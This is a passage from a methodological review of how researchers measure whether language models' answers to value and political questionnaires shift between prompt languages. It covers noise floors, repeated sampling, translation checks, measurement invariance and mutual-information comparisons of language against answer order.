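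They measured agreement between versions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when answers tend to be opposite. A perfectly consistent respondent would score close to 1 on paraphrases and close to −1 on the other two tests. The figures below come from 50 of the statements, which six students also answered.

| | Paraphrase | Negation | Semantic opposite |
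|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students under paraphrase but only about half as good at reversing its answer when the statement was reversed. Stability under paraphrase alone can make a model look more reliable than it is, because a model that tends to agree will also agree with every paraphrase. Templates also affected responses. Llama 2 7B gave the same response across all six templates for only 35.9% of the statements, compared with 82.8% for GPT-3.5.

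Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion the same year. They had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 controversial and uncontroversial topics, and paraphrase and translate them, which gave about 8,000 questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They measured how much a model's answers varied across paraphrases of one question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open answers, and the four languages. Their measure is the average distance of the answer distributions from the one in the middle. It is 0 when all the distributions are identical and reaches about 0.46 when a model flips completely between two options.

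Models with at least 34 billion parameters answered paraphrased questions, and different questions on the same topic, about as consistently as people or more so. For related questions on American topics, the average spread in answers was 0.19 for Llama 3 70B and 0.29 for 84 human participants. The models' answers were also fairly consistent across translations, but the study had no bilingual participants for comparison.

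The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Both found Llama 2 70B steady under paraphrase, and the worst results of Ceron and colleagues came from small models and from negation, which Moore and colleagues did not test. In the second study, base models were mostly more consistent than their tuned versions, but this isn't necessarily a strength, because the near-uniform answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in base models would also count as consistent.

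The averages also hide large differences between topics. Llama 3's spread was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to a complete flip, and 0 on women's rights. A single noise floor for a whole questionnaire would be too low for euthanasia and too high for women's rights, so a study that discusses individual topics needs a separate floor for each.

### Questionnaires and scenarios

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, measured the effect of rewording on two kinds of value test. They gave ten models a 40-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and 15,000 questions about what to do in situations taken from Reddit posts, each with four options expressing different values. Five language models each reworded the prompts. The coefficient of variation of the resulting scores (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for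 the scenarios.

On a six-point scale with a mean of 4, a coefficient of variation of 9.3% is a standard deviation of nearly 0.4 points. A difference of 0.2 points between languages on some value, measured with one prompt per language, would be well within the variation between prompts.

A questionnaire score averages about four items per value, whereas each value appears as an option in about 6,000 scenario questions, so much more of the noise cancels out in the scenario scores. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models' decisions are steadier than their self-descriptions. The coefficient also depends on how the scale is numbered. Answers that give 9.3% on a scale from 1 to 6 would give 12.4% on a scale from 0 to 5. The revisions changed the prompt around the items, so neither the questionnaire figure nor the scenario figure measures the effect of rewording the items themselves.

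### A thousand repeats of ten questions

If a researcher asks ten questions a thousand times each, the result is ten thousand answers, but still only ten questions. A quirk in one of them, such as an unusual word in the German version, affects all thousand of its answers. Statisticians estimate how many independent answers such a sample is worth with a formula from survey research:

effective number of answers = N / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

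Here N is the total number of answers, n is the number of repeats per question, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that is between questions rather than between repeats. If ρ is 0.5, the ten thousand answers are worth about 20 independent ones, and more repeats can't raise that number. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports values of ρ between 0.59 and 0.95 for a programming benchmark. If value questions behaved the same way, ten thousand answers would be worth between 11 and 17 independent answers.

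In Didenko and colleagues' benchmark, 225 scenarios with 30 repeats each gave 6,750 answers for most models. At the median ρ of 0.985, those answers carried about as much information as 227 independent ones. Treating all 6,750 as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. The researchers avoided this by averaging the repeats for each scenario and using the scenario as the unit of analysis.

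Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same procedure and warns that translations of a question aren't independent of one another either. One maths benchmark has 250 questions in ten languages. Counting them as 2,500 separate questions gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points for the overall score, and grouping the translations of each question raised it to 1.62. This dependence is useful for comparing languages, because subtracting the English score from the German one for each question cancels out whatever makes that question attract high or low answers in both.

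### Where each extra query helps

Suppose a study asks q questions in two languages. In each language, every question has p wordings, every wording appears with o orders of the options, and the model answers each resulting prompt r times. If D is the average difference between the languages, its variance is approximately

Var(D) = V_question/q + 2V_wording/(q × p) + 2V_order/(q × o) + 2V_repeat/(q × p × o × r)

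V_question is how much the language difference varies from question to question. V_wording, V_order and V_repeat are how much the answer to a single question varies when we reword it, reorder its options or rerun it unchanged. The last three terms have a factor of two because both languages contribute noise, here in equal amounts. Messing uses a longer formula of the same kind.

Extra repeats reduce only the last term. Extra wordings reduce the second and last terms, extra orders reduce the third and last, and extra questions reduce all four. The table compares four ways to allocate 1,600 queries, using invented variances for answers on a four-point scale: 0.16 for questions, 0.09 for wordings, 0.04 for orders and 0.36 for repeats. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the four terms.

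| | Question term | Wording term | Order term | Repeat term | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, 1 wording, 1 order, 40 repeats | 0.0080 | 0.0090 | 0.0040 | 0.0009 | ±0.29 |
| 20 questions, 10 wordings, 2 orders, 2 repeats | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.0020 | 0.0009 | ±0.21 |
| 40 questions, 10 wordings, 2 orders, 1 repeat | 0.0040 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | ±0.16 |
| 80 questions, 5 wordings, 2 orders, 1 repeat | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | ±0.12 |

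The repeat term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of queries. Each new wording or order is also a new run, so varying them doesn't reduce precision. With 20 questions and a single wording, raising the repeats from 40 to 400 would take 16,000 queries and only shrink the margin from 0.290 to 0.285. A researcher who calculated the margin from the repeats alone would report ±0.06 for the first row, and a gap of 0.2 would look highly significant. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

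Whether the question term belongs in the sum depends on the claim. For a claim about the model's values in general, the 20 questions are a sample from the many that could have been asked, so the term has to stay. If the claim is only about those 20 questions, the term drops out, and the margins in the first two rows become ±0.23 and ±0.12. The order term assumes that the researcher draws orders at random for each question. Using the normal and reversed orders instead brings the order term close to zero, for the reasons given earlier.

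The formula leaves out effects shared by all the questions in one language. For example, a German instruction to reply with a number, repeated at the end of every prompt, might raise all the answers slightly. Such an effect adds a term of 2V_instruction/t, where t is the number of versions of the instruction, and adding questions doesn't reduce it. If V_instruction is 0.01, a typical shift of a tenth of a step, then using one instruction per language widens the margin for the 80-question design from ±0.12 to ±0.30. Using five versions reduces it to ±0.17 and needs no extra queries, because the versions can rotate along with the wordings.

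Messing found this problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He calculated 95% confidence intervals from the verdicts of one judge model with one prompt. The intervals contained the target value about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around a value specific to that judge and prompt.

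Real variances have to come from a pilot study. Messing recommends a small one that crosses all the factors, followed by a calculation of where additional queries would help most. In his MMLU test, this plan started with 30 questions. Repeating every call three times with a single prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the plan's for the same budget. The best allocation may be different for value questions, since wording mattered little on MMLU. The pilot needs at least two wordings, two orders and two repeats in each language to separate their effects.

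Some errors do not vary between samples. Huang and colleagues note that if a program misreads what "yes" means after a negative question, no amount of sampling will correct the error.

### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model give nearly the same answer on every run, but this only hides its uncertainty. Suppose a model agrees with a statement in 55% of English runs and 45% of German runs at the normal temperature. At zero, it would always agree in English and never in German, so a difference of 10 percentage points would become 100. If the shares were 95% and 55%, it would always agree in both languages, and the 40-point difference would disappear.

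Miller calculates that, for yes-or-no questions whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the temperature from one to zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. In the formula above, this moves noise from the repeat term, which is easy to reduce, into the question and wording terms. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to gain precision, unless the purpose is to study the model at that setting.

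Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which a large open model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs because how the server batched requests slightly changed the calculations.

A noise floor measured at temperature zero can also be far too low. Didenko and colleagues set a floor for their English–Russian differences by randomly splitting the runs from one condition into two groups and measuring the difference between them. The typical model had given the same answer in about 99.5% of its runs, so the groups barely differed, and almost any language shift would exceed that floor. They also tested the shifts scenario by scenario, which is a stricter test. But they did not reword the scenarios, as they acknowledge, so neither test shows whether a second Russian wording would have moved the answers as far as the switch from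 English did.

### Dropping unstable answers

Some researchers deal with noise by keeping only the answers or models that pass stability tests. Ceron and colleagues analysed political leanings using only the statements on which a model passed every test. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, ran a slightly modified version of the tests in five languages and kept the 6 of 15 models that passed at least half of them on average. They found very few differences between languages in these fairly stable models, but the other nine could behave differently.

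Removing questions with unstable answers can also discard meaningful results. A model that agrees with a statement exactly half the time, in every wording, is giving a repeatable answer, but it fails the sampling test. Moore and colleagues found that models were less consistent on controversial topics, so a filter can also remove the questions on which languages are most likely to differ. And if a model answers consistently in English but inconsistently in German, a rule that requires stability in both languages removes that language difference from the results.

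For example, a model might agree with 60 of 100 statements every time in both languages. On each of the other 40, it agrees in 70% of English runs and 40% of German runs. Both rates are too close to 50% to pass the sampling test, so the filtered comparison covers only the first 60 statements and shows no difference between the languages. Comparing all 100 shows a difference of 12 percentage points. Both results are correct, but the filtered one doesn't describe the whole questionnaire. It's better to keep every question in the main analysis, accept the wider margin of error, and report the filtered result alongside it with the share of questions dropped in each language.

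## Checking whether a language difference comes from the translation

Rewording a question within German measures how much the German answers depend on wording. But if the first German translation turned "should" into "must", five paraphrases of it would probably all contain "must". The gap between the English and German answers would then look large and stable even though the translation caused it.

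### How a translation alters an answer

"The state should reduce inequality" and "The state must reduce inequality" express different degrees of commitment, and a model that agrees with the first may reject the second. One such change can shift a model's economic score substantially, because only 18 of the 62 Political Compass statements count towards the economic axis, which runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Changing a single answer from "disagree" to "agree" moves a model by 0.5 to 1 unit on that axis, according to the scoring weights in *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026).

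Scale labels can distort results more because they recur with every question. A translator could render "rather important" in German as *eher wichtig*, which means more important than not, or as *ziemlich wichtig*, which is closer to "fairly important". Someone with a lukewarm opinion will find *eher wichtig* easier to choose. If it attracts answers that would otherwise have been "not very important", everything looks more important in German.

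Some words change the meaning of a question even when they are translated correctly. "Liberal" suggests the left to most Americans, whereas *liberal* in Spanish and *libéral* in French often suggest support for free markets. A model could approve of "liberal policies" in English and reject them in French even if it expressed the same political opinions in both languages.

The instruction needs translating too. If "Answer with a number from 1 to 4" stays in English, the German condition mixes two languages, which could understate the shift or produce an effect that neither language has alone. Readers can check this only if a study prints the full prompt in every language, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues do in the supplement to their main study.

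### What each translation method can miss

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Official version | The survey or website supplies its own translation | Old errors, and deliberate changes to suit local readers |
| Machine translation | Software translates each item from the original | Mismatched scale labels, the wrong form of address, political associations |
| Team translation | Several translators draft separately, then a group reviews, decides, pretests and documents | Whatever the whole group overlooks |
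| Back-translation | A second translator puts the translation back into the original language, and researchers compare the two | Problems that vanish on the way back |

Only an official version has the advantage of giving the model the same words that people answered. But *People Are Not Just Their Countries* warns that models were probably trained on the World Values Survey's questions and published results. Official versions also vary widely in how carefully they are prepared. The World Values Survey puts its versions through rounds of validation, while a website such as the Political Compass may do much less.

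Studies with many languages usually use machine translation. Helwe and colleagues used it for 33 languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that Helwe and colleagues' results therefore can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of its translation.

Back-translation appeals to researchers who can't read the target language because it gives them English text to inspect. Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, compared the results of back-translation with native speakers' checks of the translation itself. Back-translation uncovered problems, but it also raised quite a few false alarms and detected supposed flaws inconsistently.

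Back translation also tends to favor literal translations, even though they often make a question work differently in the new language, according to cApStAn's *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*. A formal and an informal "you" both come back as "you" in English, so comparing the English versions can't show which one the translator used. A mismatch between a question and its answer options can also disappear when the text is translated back. cApStAn sells translation services, but anyone can confirm these particular failures by trying a few sentences.

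Team translation catches more of this because its members discuss the translation directly. In planning an experiment to compare the two methods, Behr and Hanke (2019) caution that the result depends heavily on the people involved, so a weak team could do worse than a good translator working alone.

Comparing the lengths of the original and the translation can quickly reveal missing text. Didenko and colleagues divided the number of words in each Russian scenario by the number in the English one. The average ratio was 0.89, but five of the 225 items were more than three standard deviations from it, and three of those had ratios of only 0.31, 0.45 and 0.54. Ratios that low suggest that part of the scenario is missing from the Russian text. This check can only supplement a careful reading, because it doesn't detect errors that leave the length the same, such as a changed verb.

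### When answers in two languages are comparable

Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group or language compared. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests made for humans, uses this formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the answer, ξ is the underlying value, g is the group, and F is the distribution of answers. Among respondents with the same underlying value, the distribution of answers must not depend on the group.

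In practice, researchers describe each question with a simple equation and test its parts:

x = τ + λξ + ε

The loading λ is how much the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer when the underlying value is zero, and ε is noise. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* explains the three levels that researchers usually test:

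- Configural invariance requires the same questions to reflect the value in every group. It fails if going to religious services reflects faith in one country and mostly family custom in another.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Researchers can then compare how strongly the value is related to something else, such as age.
- Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and it is the level that comparing averages calls for.

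Measuring a cross-language shift means comparing averages, so it requires the third level. The next table uses invented numbers for a question about religion, on a scale where 4 means "very important".

| | Intercept | Loading | Answer when religiosity is 2 | Answer when religiosity is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| German with a stronger verb | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
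| German with a vaguer term | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

With the stronger verb, the question has metric but not scalar invariance, and the respondent looks half a step less religious in German at any level of religiosity. With the vaguer term, metric invariance fails too. The same increase in religiosity raises the answer by 1 in English and 0.5 in German, so a country persona would seem to have half as much effect in German.

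A formal test needs several questions about the same value and many respondents who hold it to different degrees. The researcher first fits the equations with separate loadings for each group, then requires equal loadings, then equal intercepts as well, and checks how much worse the fit becomes at each step. With only one question, a lower intercept and a less religious respondent produce the same answer, so no statistical test can distinguish them.

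A single language model isn't a group of respondents either. Its repeated runs differ mostly because of sampling, and five models are too few to represent a population. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore check whether the conclusions stay the same when the translation, the wording or the questionnaire changes, instead of attempting the formal test.

Even a questionnaire that passes the formal invariance test may not be comparable across languages. If the German labels raise every answer by the same amount, the whole increase can appear in the test as a difference in the underlying value. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) likewise concludes that invariance doesn't guarantee equivalence.

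### The dispute over the human data

The human data that researchers compare models with often fail these tests. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) found that an index combining World Values Survey questions on autonomy, choice, equality and voice is not invariant across countries or cultural zones. According to *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Alemán and Woods found that the survey's value scales lacked even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Other researchers, however, found metric invariance for Schwartz's portrait questions in the European Social Survey.

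The result of an invariance test depends on the scale and on the type of test. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* tested two sets of World Values Survey questions in 60 countries. For the first set, which asks whether features such as free elections are essential to democracy, standard tests showed some invariance, but not enough to compare countries accurately. A newer method that lets loadings and intercepts differ somewhat between countries still gave reasonably precise national averages. The second set, which asks the same question about features such as military rule, failed at the configural level.

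Some survey researchers think that the tests are too strict. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that much of the failure is arithmetic. When almost everyone in a country chooses the top answer, there is little variation left, so the correlations between questions weaken even if people understand the questions perfectly well. They also found that non-invariance made no difference to how the scores related to other variables. (Welzel created the index of emancipative values, as Didenko and colleagues note.)

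Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that suitable statistical models can handle answers bunched at the end of a scale. They add that checking scores against other variables already assumes the scores are comparable, and give two examples in which ignoring invariance substantially distorted the conclusions. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answered in *Against the Mainstream*. Kusano and colleagues (2025) criticised the tests again in *The mismeasure of culture*. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, accepts part of their case but questions the alternative.

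Bratt's data suggest that allowing for non-invariance sometimes makes little practical difference. For questions about trust, asked of 546,954 people in 39 European countries, simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from scores that allowed for it. But trust in Europe is a fairly easy case. Welzel and colleagues also argue that averaging over many people removes measurement errors. Averaging does remove random errors, but it doesn't remove the error caused by a mistranslated verb.

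For language models, the dispute mainly affects claims about cultural closeness. A model's distances from the American, German and Turkish averages on the religion question are comparable only if "rather important" means the same in all three surveys. If it doesn't, part of each distance comes from the questionnaire. A cross-language shift within one model doesn't have this problem because it is measured without human data, but errors in the translated questions can still affect it.

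### Five models in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues carried out the most direct test of whether translation explains why a model's answers shift between languages. They gave the Political Compass questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French, using the official version in each language. The prompt assigned no political identity. They sent each statement in a separate call, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and the model replied with a number from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They ran the questionnaire four times per model in each language at a temperature of 0.5 and got 3,711 usable answers out of 3,720.

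For each model and axis, they calculated three shifts (Spanish minus English, French minus English and Spanish minus French), 30 in all. To check whether a shift depended on a few statements, they resampled the statements with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the shift each time. They call a shift robust if the resulting interval excludes zero. Thirteen of the 30 shifts were robust, two of them only with a 90% interval. Each of the other eleven was more than twice its standard deviation across the four runs.

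In almost every case, the models stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side, but their order changed. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places between English and each of the other languages, depending on the axis. Some of these reversals mean little, because GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.064 apart on the social axis in English. The five models were also close together on the economic axis in English, an average of 0.575 apart, while switching to Spanish moved a model by 0.80 on average.

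The researchers then tested the translations in two ways. Before looking at the answers, they checked the official Spanish version for changes of meaning and flagged ten of the 62 statements. These accounted for 17% of the total movement between English and Spanish on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, not much more than ten average statements would. Leaving out the flagged statements did not change the sign of any robust Spanish–English shift.

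They also used DeepL, a machine translation service, to make new Spanish and French versions from the English. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official text. Twelve of the thirteen robust shifts kept their direction and stayed robust. Mistral's economic shift in Spanish shrank from −1.719 to −1.188 and was no longer robust. Six other shifts became robust with the new versions, and Qwen's economic difference between Spanish and French changed from −0.312 to +1.062.

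Finally, they reworded all three versions by having DeepL translate them into German and back. The table gives the economic shifts from English, with robust ones in bold. A positive shift means the model looks more right-wing than it does in English.

| | Spanish, official | Spanish, retranslated | Spanish, all reworded | French, official | French, retranslated | French, all reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
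| GPT-3.5 | **+2.125** | **+2.656** | −0.031 | **+4.781** | **+5.625** | **+2.594** |
| GPT-4o | −0.062 | −0.625 | **−1.906** | −0.938 | **−1.917** | −2.031 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.094 | +0.250 | **−1.031** | **−1.719** | **−1.625** | **−3.062** |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.000 | +0.594 | **−1.469** | +0.312 | −0.469 | −0.500 |
| Mistral Large | **−1.719** | −1.188 | **−1.562** | −1.312 | **−1.750** | −1.531 |

Eleven of the original thirteen robust shifts remained after the rewording, counting both axes and all three language pairs. GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish disappeared completely. Qwen, which had no robust shifts with the official versions, had three after the rewording.

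### The English side of the comparison

These tests do not establish that GPT-3.5's Spanish shift was a translation artifact. Retranslating the Spanish left the shift intact, and the reworded test changed the English as well.

GPT-3.5's other results suggest that rewording mainly changed its English answers. With the official wording, it was 2.656 units further left in Spanish than in French, and after rewording the difference was 2.625. The gap between English and Spanish fell by 2.16 units, and the gap between English and French fell by 2.19. If rewording had mainly changed the Spanish answers, the difference between Spanish and French should have changed too.

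Both gaps from English also moved left for GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen, by 0.8 to 1.8 units, while Mistral's barely changed. The researchers report that rewording the English alone moved four models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 units, which would produce this leftward shift in the gaps. They collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so they don't attribute the movement entirely to wording.

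This also weakens the result that twelve of thirteen shifts remained after retranslation. Both the official and the retranslated comparisons subtract the same English answers. If something in the official English wording pushes models to the left, both the official translations and the retranslations will look further right. Retranslation is good evidence that the official Spanish and French wording didn't cause the shifts, but it doesn't test the English wording.

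*Same Model, Different Politics?*, the first version of Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study, argued that shifts in French as well as Spanish suggested that translation wasn't the cause. This didn't rule out translation, because both comparisons used the same English questionnaire and the French translation could have had its own errors. The later retranslation test was an improvement.

It isn't clear which English wording deserves more trust. The scoring weights were made for the official wording. The reworded version was translated into German and back, which can change the meaning as well as the words. The researchers chose a mechanical method to limit their own influence, but as a result no translator judged whether each statement still meant the same thing. A further 9 of the 62 English statements came back unchanged, including two that had contributed heavily to the social shifts.

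On the second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, GPT-5.2, Qwen and Mistral all moved robustly to the economic left in Spanish, and GPT-3.5's move to the right disappeared. These four models' results are closer to those on the reworded Political Compass than to those on the official one, which would fit a peculiarity in the official English wording. This evidence is weak, because IDRlabs publishes no scoring weights and the researchers devised their own in the first version of the study. They also note that, of the three models that moved left in Spanish, only Mistral did so robustly on both questionnaires in their official wording.

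Mistral's result has held up best. In the first version of the study, at a temperature of zero and with no political identity assigned in the prompt, its economic shift in Spanish was −1.750, almost the same as the later −1.719. The headline figure in that version was +0.125, however, because it averaged six prompts, five of which told the model to answer as a supporter of an Argentine political movement. Several of these identities moved Mistral to the right in Spanish and cancelled the leftward shift.

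### A habit of disagreeing would survive every translation

A directional response bias can persist through both retranslation and rewording. On 31 of the 43 social statements, disagreeing gives a more libertarian score than agreeing. Under the published weights, a model that agreed with every statement would score +2.41 on the social axis, and one that disagreed with every statement would score −2.41. GPT-4o and Mistral scored 2.41 and 2.04 units more libertarian in French. A stronger tendency to answer "disagree" in French could produce shifts of that size whichever translation was used.

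The economic axis is better balanced, with nine statements in each direction. Agreeing with everything gives a score of +0.38 and disagreeing with everything gives −0.25, so either habit pulls a model towards the centre. GPT-3.5 landed near the centre of both axes in French, at −0.87 and 0.31, compared with −5.65 and −3.87 in English. This large shift may have occurred because the model answered less by content in French, rather than because it expressed more right-wing opinions. It wasn't answering at random, since its answers to the two French translations had a correlation of 0.83, but this was the lowest correlation of any model. Testing reversed versions of the statements would help to show which explanation is right.

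### Why a perfect translation is not neutral

Even if every word, label and instruction matches, the model may answer differently because it learned each language from different texts. It is more likely to interpret "the government" as Germany's government when the question is in German, while in Spanish the phrase could refer to the government of any of about twenty countries. A model may also infer from the language where the user lives and adapt its answer, much as it would if the prompt named a country.

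*AIPsychoBench* (2025) contains a likely example. It gave models psychological questionnaires in several languages and compared the scores with those in English. The largest difference in Arabic was on a scale measuring how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love, where the average score was higher than in English by 20.2% of the maximum score. Phrases that mention God are common in everyday Arabic, so even a flawless translation might produce a higher score. A translation error could also have contributed.

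This kind of effect is not a translation artifact, and a researcher who wants to know what Arabic speakers receive should keep it in the results. But it doesn't establish that the model holds a different value in Arabic, because the model may only have assumed a different setting. Researchers can test this by naming the same setting in both languages, for example by asking about the Canadian government in English and French. If the gap narrows, part of it came from the assumed setting.

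Naming a political movement is less useful for this check, because a label such as *peronista* can have different associations in Spanish and English, which adds a second translation problem. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues assigned their models the five Argentine identities, Qwen showed robust shifts between languages that it hadn't shown without them, while Mistral's robust shifts disappeared.

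### The order of the checks

It makes sense to balance the option order and add reversed statements first, since a new translation won't correct either bias. The translation checks can then run from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Read the whole prompt in every language, including the instruction and scale labels, and compare text lengths to find omissions.
2. Have bilingual reviewers flag questions whose meaning has changed, before anyone sees the answers.
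3. Run the official versions several times and check whether the gap exceeds the noise floor. If it doesn't, there is no difference to explain yet.
4. Recalculate the gap without the flagged questions, and check whether a handful of the others produce most of it.
5. Repeat the test with an independent translation, preferably by a team.
6. Reword the original as well as the translations, have someone check the meaning, and report how far each language's score moved on its own. The gap alone can't show which side changed.
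7. Use a second questionnaire on the same subject. If the shift changes direction, the claim should be about the first questionnaire and not about the model's values.

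## Which differences between prompt languages hold up

None of the studies below applies every one of these checks, but several apply enough of them to show which differences deserve some trust.

### Eight European languages

Labat and colleagues took the most care over translation and option order. They used 24 European Values Study questions, each with five possible answers including a neutral one, in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The wording was always what human translators had written for the survey. They presented each question with its answers in all 120 orders, with letters or numbers as labels, and with nothing, a space or a new line after the final "Answer:". This made 5,760 prompts per question across the eight languages. First-token scoring gave one fixed answer to each prompt.

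Most models answered too inconsistently to study further. The researchers gave more than thirty models a trial set of ten questions and measured how often each model gave its most common answer. Random answering would give 20%, and only seven models, all instruction-tuned, scored above 40%. These seven then answered all 24 questions. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer in 59% of prompts on average, or 77% if "agree strongly" counts as "agree" and "disagree strongly" as "disagree".

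The next table covers the four statements on which languages differed most. Each cell gives the number of languages in which the model's most common answer was agreement, neutral or disagreement, in that order. For example, 7–0–1 means it mostly agreed in seven languages and mostly disagreed in one.

| | You need a job to develop your talents | Adult children should care for ailing parents | Work comes before spare time | Having children is a duty to society |
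|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7–0–1 | 8–0–0 | 2–3–3 | 1–1–6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3–4–1 | 5–2–1 | 0–3–5 | 1–0–7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2–6–0 | 3–5–0 | 0–3–5 | 1–7–0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4–2–2 | 6–1–1 | 2–1–5 | 0–5–3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3–2–3 | 2–3–3 | 1–1–6 | 1–4–3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7–1–0 | 7–1–0 | 5–1–2 | 3–1–4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5–1–2 | 3–0–5 | 2–0–6 | 1–0–7 |

On three other statements the languages hardly differed. In all eight languages, all seven models mostly disagreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. They also mostly agreed that same-sex couples are equally good parents and that they would give part of their income to prevent pollution. The only exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, which was neutral in one language on each of these two statements. A habit of agreeing couldn't explain both the agreement and the disagreement, so these look like opinions the models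 express whatever the language.

Labat and colleagues suspect that training models to be harmless settled their answers on discrimination and the environment but not on work and family duties. Another possible explanation is that models tend to agree more in some languages than in others. This would change their answers to statements where they could easily go either way, but not to statements where they strongly favor one answer. The study did not test this with reversed versions of its statements, and it used only one wording per language. Several statements also name a country, such as one about concern for elderly people in Great Britain, so the country probably changed along with the language. This problem does not affect the four statements with the most divided answers, since none of them names a country.

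### Measuring how much the language matters

To put a number on these splits, Labat and colleagues used mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They measured uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

H(R) = −Σ p(r) × log₂ p(r)

Here p(r) is the share of prompts that received answer r. The entropy is 0 if a model always gives the same answer, 1 if it divides evenly between two answers, and 1.585 if it divides evenly among agreeing, disagreeing and neutral. The mutual information between the answer R and the language L is then

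I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

where H(R | L) is the average entropy within a single language.

Suppose a model agrees with a statement in 75% of prompts in four languages and 25% of prompts in the other four, and otherwise disagrees. Overall it agrees half the time, so the entropy of its responses, H(R), is 1 bit. Within any one language the entropy is 0.81 bits, so knowing the language reduces it by 0.19 bits. The average reduction for Llama 3.1 70B over the 24 questions was almost exactly that. Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest average, at 0.35 bits.

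Averaged over the models, the prompt language accounted for 0.56 bits for the statement about jobs and talents, 0.38 to 0.43 for the other three in the table, and 0.12 to 0.15 for the statements about hiring, pollution and same-sex parents. It accounted for 0.25 bits for "Work is a duty towards society", which the researchers use to illustrate a multitude.

Mutual information can never exceed the entropy, so it is low whenever the answers vary little. On the hiring statement, the average entropy was only 0.32 bits, and the prompt language accounted for more than a third of it. On care for ailing parents, the language accounted for a similar share, 0.43 bits out of 1.24. The figure for hiring is therefore low because models nearly always rejected the statement, not because the exceptions were unrelated to language.

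### Language against answer order

The researchers calculated the same quantity for the order of the answers. The second pair of columns gives a normalised version.

| | Language, bits | Order, bits | Language, normalised | Order, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.276 | 0.238 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.199 | 0.227 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
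| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.238 | 0.258 | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.353 | 0.260 | 0.146 | 0.060 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.258 | 0.261 | 0.104 | 0.059 |

Before normalisation, the order told more about the answer than the language did in four of the seven models. After it, language was ahead in all seven, and Labat and colleagues conclude that the language is the more informative of the two. But the formula largely decides that result. It is

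normalised value = 2 × I(R; X) / (H(R) + H(X))

and H(X) is 3 bits for eight equally common languages but 6.9 bits for 120 equally common orders. A model whose answers depended on nothing but the order could score at most 0.37, whereas one whose answers depended on nothing but the language could reach 0.69.

The raw figures have the opposite fault. Each language has 720 answers per question, but each order has only 48, and small groups differ from one another by chance. Order would therefore seem informative even if it had no effect at all. A standard approximation for this inflation, in bits, is

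(number of answers − 1) × (number of groups − 1) / (2N × ln 2)

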